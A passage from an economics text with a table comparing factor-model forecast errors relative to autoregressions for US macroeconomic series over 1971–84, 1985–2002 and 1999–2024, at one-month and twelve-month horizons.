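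The table below compares the real-time results from 1999 on with D'Agostino and colleagues' results for two earlier periods. Each figure is a factor model's MSE relative to an autoregression's. In the earlier periods, the two models differ only by the factors. From 1999 on, the benchmark is an AR(1), and the factor model can include more lags of the series being forecast, which gives it an advantage. The single-month target puts it at a disadvantage at twelve months. The figures for prices, housing, and money and credit from 1999 on are group medians. The interest rate is the Treasury bill rate in the earlier periods and the federal funds rate in the last.

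| Series | 1 month, 1971–84 | 1 month, 1985–2002 | 1 month, 1999–2024 | 12 months, 1971–84 | 12 months, 1985–2002 | 12 months, 1999–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 1.24 | 1.05 |
| Payroll employment | 0.78 | 1.07 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Consumer prices | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
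| Short-term interest rate | 0.94 | 1.04 | 2.48 | 0.73 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| Housing | – | – | 0.88 | – | – | 1.05 |
| Money and credit | – | – | 0.99 | – | – | 1.02 |
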